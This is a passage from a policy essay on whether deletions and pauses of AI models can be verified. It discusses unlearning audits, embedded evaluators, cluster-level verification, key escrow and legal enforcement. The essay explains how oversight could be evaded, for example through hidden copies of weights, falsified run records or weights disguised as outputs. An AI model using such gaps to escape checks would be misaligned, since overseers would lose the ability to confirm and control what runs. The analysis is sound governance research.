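The FTC objected to how Paravision had built its models, and a company that trains an equally good model on lawful data may sell it. Paravision's quick recovery therefore does not mean that the remedy failed. The remedy should put the company roughly where it would be if it had never used the photos, and deleting the data, the models and everything derived from them comes fairly close to doing that.

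Besides its engineers' experience, Paravision kept its earnings and presumably some customers who had noticed its ranking in March 2020, before the new model existed. A deletion order can't take back these gains, but a payment could at least offset them.

Retraining on lawful data properly removes what the model gained from unlawful data, and so does an exact unlearning method if the company planned for one. Approximate unlearning is weaker because the model may still benefit from data that it no longer repeats. A court might reasonably accept it when the unlawful share is tiny and retraining would be grossly disproportionate. It should be much less willing to accept it for a model like Everalbum's, where users' faces were a large part of what the company had taken.

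### Removing a danger

For a dangerous model, a recovery like Paravision's would be a failure, because a model retrained on licensed data could help design a pathogen just as deadly. Deletion stops people from copying the file, which is the easiest way to get the capability, but they could still get it in other ways. Deletion helps most when the model was never released or open to outside queries, and the people likely to misuse it could not afford to train their own. On the central estimate, those people might then have to wait one to three years, and defenders could use that time to fix software or prepare for an outbreak.

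Deleting a model does little to stop a rich state with good researchers from building a similar one, and even less to stop the developer that built the original. That developer would also have to stop training models of similar ability, as Anthropic's 2025 policy required. Without that rule, Anthropic could have deleted a dangerous model and trained a more dangerous one within months.

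## Can outsiders check a pause or a deletion?

A company that reports deleting a model is asking outsiders to believe that no copy survives anywhere. Consider a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each:

$$10^{12}\ \text{parameters} \times 1\ \text{byte} = 1\ \text{terabyte}$$

That fits on one pocket-sized drive, and an employee with a 10-gigabit connection could copy it in about 13 minutes.

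Running the model takes more equipment, but not much. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold the weights with room to spare. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would let people keep 16 H100s outside monitored data centres. A small group could therefore use a hidden copy, but could not serve millions of customers with it.

Training a successor is much harder to hide than a copy of a model's weights. Finishing a run of $10^{26}$ operations in a month would take 100,000 H100s. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. Inspectors can therefore check a training pause with evidence about a few enormous sites, while checking a deletion requires evidence about every drive that the company's staff could have used.

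### Sworn statements and the people behind them

Regulators mostly confirm a deletion by requiring the company to swear to it. The FTC also required paperwork to support Everalbum's sworn statements. For ten years, the company had to record who worked on anything covered by the order, what their jobs were and, if they had left, why. It also had to give its managers a copy of the order and collect their signatures. If the agency asked for more records or sworn reports, Everalbum had ten days to produce them.

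These rules are valuable mainly because they create witnesses. An investigator who doubted the deletion would have a list of engineers to contact, including some who no longer needed the company's goodwill. The order provided only for voluntary interviews, but the FTC kept its ordinary legal powers to compel evidence. Perjury can also bring up to five years in prison, which should discourage whoever signs the statement from lying if there is a chance of being caught.

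A deletion certificate may cover data but not models. According to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, but gave its assurance about the models to Representative Trahan's office. If so, it never certified to the regulator that the models were gone. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, and The Next Web noted that versions might survive elsewhere through licensing or derived models.

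No regulator appears to have tested technically whether a company deleted a model, for instance by searching its servers or looking for traces of the data in its later models. No company appears to have paid a penalty for keeping a model that a regulator had told it to delete. Regulators have, however, acted against companies that kept data too long. This was one of the charges against Everalbum, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse*. The Weight Watchers penalty was partly for keeping children's data longer than necessary, according to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel. Companies may have obeyed orders to delete models, but nobody seems to have checked, so the lack of penalties is only weak evidence that they did.

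### Technical tests of deletion

An inspector can confirm that a particular drive no longer holds a file. In a technique computer scientists proposed in 2010, the inspector fills the drive with random data and then requests pieces of it back. If the returned data is correct, the drive has no room left for anything else. The inspector has to know the drive's true capacity, and the test can't detect a copy on another drive.

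When a company keeps a model but claims to have removed certain data from it, there is still a model to examine. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, divides the tests into those that examine a model's behaviour and those that examine its weights. Behavioural tests can miss knowledge that a little further training would bring back. Some tests of the weights compare the model with one that never saw the data, but for a large language model, building that second model requires the expensive retraining the company wanted to avoid.

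*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven unlearning methods on models of three sizes. None gave users verifiable evidence of deletion while also removing the data well, preserving the model's other abilities and concealing whose data had been in the training set. This is hard partly because a signal clear enough to prove that somebody's record was removed also reveals that the record was once there. The paper's solution is to strengthen the signal after unlearning, let an auditor with internal access see it, and suppress it in the answers everyone else gets.

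This worked well in the paper's tests, but it requires the company to keep the original model until the audit is over, because the auditor compares the new model with it. The company also creates the signal itself, so a regulator would want to know whether a dishonest company could create it without removing anything.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove a mathematical statement without revealing the data behind it, so an auditor would not need to see the weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a system that proves that training took place as claimed, that the company made the model unlearn a given record, and that the record is no longer in the data set. However, someone with access to the model from both before and after the unlearning may be able to reconstruct the deleted data by comparing the two versions.

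Such proofs also require planning. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that such verification depends on a prescribed training method, saved records or developer-generated proofs, so it works most naturally when a developer builds it in from the start. A regulator who receives a complaint about an ordinary finished model will often have none of these. Even a perfect proof applies only to the model the company presents and doesn't show whether the company kept the old one.

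### Evaluators with an employee's access

A pause is easier to check because outsiders can watch what the company does. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture that month (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026) and added METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in October (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

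With that kind of access, an evaluator could look up which jobs had loaded a paused model and ask engineers what they were working on. This would be especially useful when a developer pauses a model's internal use. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that in November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Customers could not confirm this, but six people with internal accounts might be able to.

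Testing the finished model would not reveal any of this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, long before release, and that many depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. The argument is sound, though Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, hopes to do more embedded evaluation.

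Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially. METR, which does this work unpaid, meets these criteria fairly well. Accenture's independence is less clear, since it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

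OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and two months later OpenAI announced a pilot with the research organisations Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

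That rule would seriously hinder checks on a pause, because managers may not think to approve the employee most worth hearing from. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they can publish what they learn from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. They may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential evidence, but it can't ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

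By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the pilot's scope. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke of Apollo complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Whoever is right about the original terms, an evaluator who sees only one training run cannot confirm that the others have stopped.

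Evaluators have gained more freedom to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the post. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR could at least disclose that the company had made redactions and whether METR's own conclusions depended on them. Redactions should also matter less in a report on a pause than in one on research speed, because readers mostly need to know whether anyone ran the model, and a company would struggle to call that a trade secret.

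Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussing verification is premature because companies make few safety claims that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute. This is a good objection to a promise to resume "when safeguards are adequate", but it has less force against a promise that nobody will run a named model before 1 March. A developer that wants outsiders to trust its pause could make its promises more specific, like the second one.

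### Logs, boards and whistleblowers

| Evidence of a pause | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Which accounts opened the weights and which jobs loaded them | Copies and machines outside the logging system |
| Reports to a board or regulator | What managers will put their names to | Whatever managers hide or do not know |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden copies and secret projects | Secrets that very few people share |
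| Embedded evaluators | Day-to-day compliance within their remit | Teams and systems that they cannot see |
| Power use and satellite images | Whether a large site exists and is busy | Which model it is running |

A company could make its logs more trustworthy by giving an outsider a short digital fingerprint of them every day. If anyone later changed an entry, the logs would no longer match the fingerprint. But this would not reveal anything the company had never recorded.

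Whistleblowers are probably the best protection against a hidden copy, since inspectors can't search every drive. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the Act, but it mainly covers staff who assess or manage safety risks. An infrastructure engineer who found a forgotten copy might have to rely on more general employment law, and breaking a purely voluntary pause might not be illegal.

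### Proving what a cluster has run

Inspectors cannot use satellite images or electricity readings to determine whether a laboratory has paused a model if the laboratory has moved its chips to other work, as developers did in 2026. They need evidence of what the chips are computing.

One approach is to repeat parts of it. Under a proposal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the operator gives a full record of a training run to a data centre that both sides trust, and the inspector re-runs selected segments there. Suppose the operator has falsified 1% of the segments and the inspector tests 300 at random. The chance of catching at least one false segment is

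$$1-0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

If the run has 100,000 segments, that means repeating only 0.3% of the work. The inspector also has to allow for small numerical differences between runs, which a clever cheat might exploit.

Sampling works here because the operator has handed over a complete record. The same catalogue of methods suggests having chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, to catch an operator that left a training run out of its record. An inspector could then check whether the declared run would have produced those snapshots. In June 2025, the catalogue rated this logging as one to five years away.

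*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that issue certificates for their work and record how much computation each job took. An inspector could compare the total with the cluster's capacity and ask about any gap. According to the paper, watching what enters and leaves a cluster is not enough on its own, because an operator could disguise model weights as harmless outputs or generate training data inside the cluster instead of bringing it in.

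*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of everything that passes in and out of a cluster, as evidence that no undeclared work ran there. An inspector would still have to confirm that the operator had described the work correctly and that the rules allowed it. The method does not cover computers that the operator has hidden.

A halt to research is even harder to verify, because a promising idea may need few chips to test. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence gathering. Some are not ready for use, and Scher concedes that others may prove undesirable. No frontier developer appears to have used any of the cluster-level methods to prove to outsiders that it had paused.

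### Giving somebody else a key

A developer could also store a paused model so that restarting it requires other parties' agreement. It would encrypt the weights and divide the key among five holders, such as itself, a regulator, an evaluator and two independent trustees. Any three holders could rebuild the key, but two could learn nothing about it from their shares. The developer could keep the encrypted file, which would be useless without the key. The holders would agree in advance on what safeguards or test results would justify releasing their shares.

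If each holder independently has a 5% chance of losing its share to a thief, the chance that the thief collects at least three is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}(0.05)^i(0.95)^{5-i} \approx 0.12\%$$

compared with 5% if one organisation holds the whole key. The holders could also lose shares by accident. If that chance is 5% each as well, there is another 0.12% chance that nobody can ever open the file. Requiring four shares would make theft harder but accidental loss more likely.

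The assumption of independence is optimistic, because several holders might use the same cloud service or fall for the same trick. Small nonprofits are also tempting targets. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR (2026) access to public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, other attackers probed its systems and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. An organisation with part of the key to a frontier model could expect much more capable attackers. A government agency might defend its share better, though some people would worry that the government would use the model.

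To study the paused model, researchers would have to reassemble the key and decrypt the weights on a working system, where somebody could copy them. The key holders could limit this risk by allowing work only in a secure facility that the developer did not control.

A dishonest developer could still keep an unencrypted copy from before the handover. Custody is therefore most useful for an honest developer that worries that it or a future owner will give in to commercial pressure. That worry seems realistic. Businesses already use a related arrangement called software escrow, in which an outside agent holds source code and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt. But no frontier developer appears to have placed a paused model in outside custody or split the key with outsiders.

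### Taking a broken promise to court

A false public statement about a pause may be illegal, even though a promise to pause is not normally a contract with the public. The FTC can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their decision to buy or use a product. It does not have to prove actual injury, according to a legal outline from ANA, an American advertisers' association. The agency used its power over deception in the Everalbum case, so it could also act against a company that falsely announced that it had deleted a model.

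The FTC has also challenged a company's claim about how it trained an AI model. Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as trained on a wide range of material, but the agency alleged that the company had tuned it only for academic writing, according to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims*. As a first offender, Workado paid no penalty, but it had to keep evidence for its claims and file four annual compliance reports, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*.

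A company's promise to pause until a model is safe is much harder to challenge in court than its claim to have deleted the weights. The deletion claim is either true or false, but a company may mean its promise to pause and later change its mind. The FTC would probably have to show that the company never intended to pause, or that it kept advertising the pause after abandoning it. It would also have to show that customers cared about the pause. Anthropic published its new policy when it dropped its deletion clause, so it would be difficult to argue that it had deceived anyone about the change.

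Investors can also sue over materially false statements, and Anthropic has already told them about its safety thresholds. But a company that secretly breaks a pause may earn more by doing so, and its shareholders would normally have a claim only if they lost money when the truth came out. Any damages would go to them, not to the people the model had put at risk. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague assurances, such as a statement that a company takes safety seriously.

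California's frontier AI law makes it riskier for large developers to lie about a pause, but it does not stop them from openly ending one. It requires them to publish a safety framework and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

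If a model hurts somebody, the victim may be able to sue under ordinary negligence law, and a broken pause could be useful evidence that the developer knew of the danger. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says he wants any new AI law to leave this liability intact. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that liability is enough on its own, because the incentives are misaligned. Victims also can't bring this kind of lawsuit until the harm has happened.
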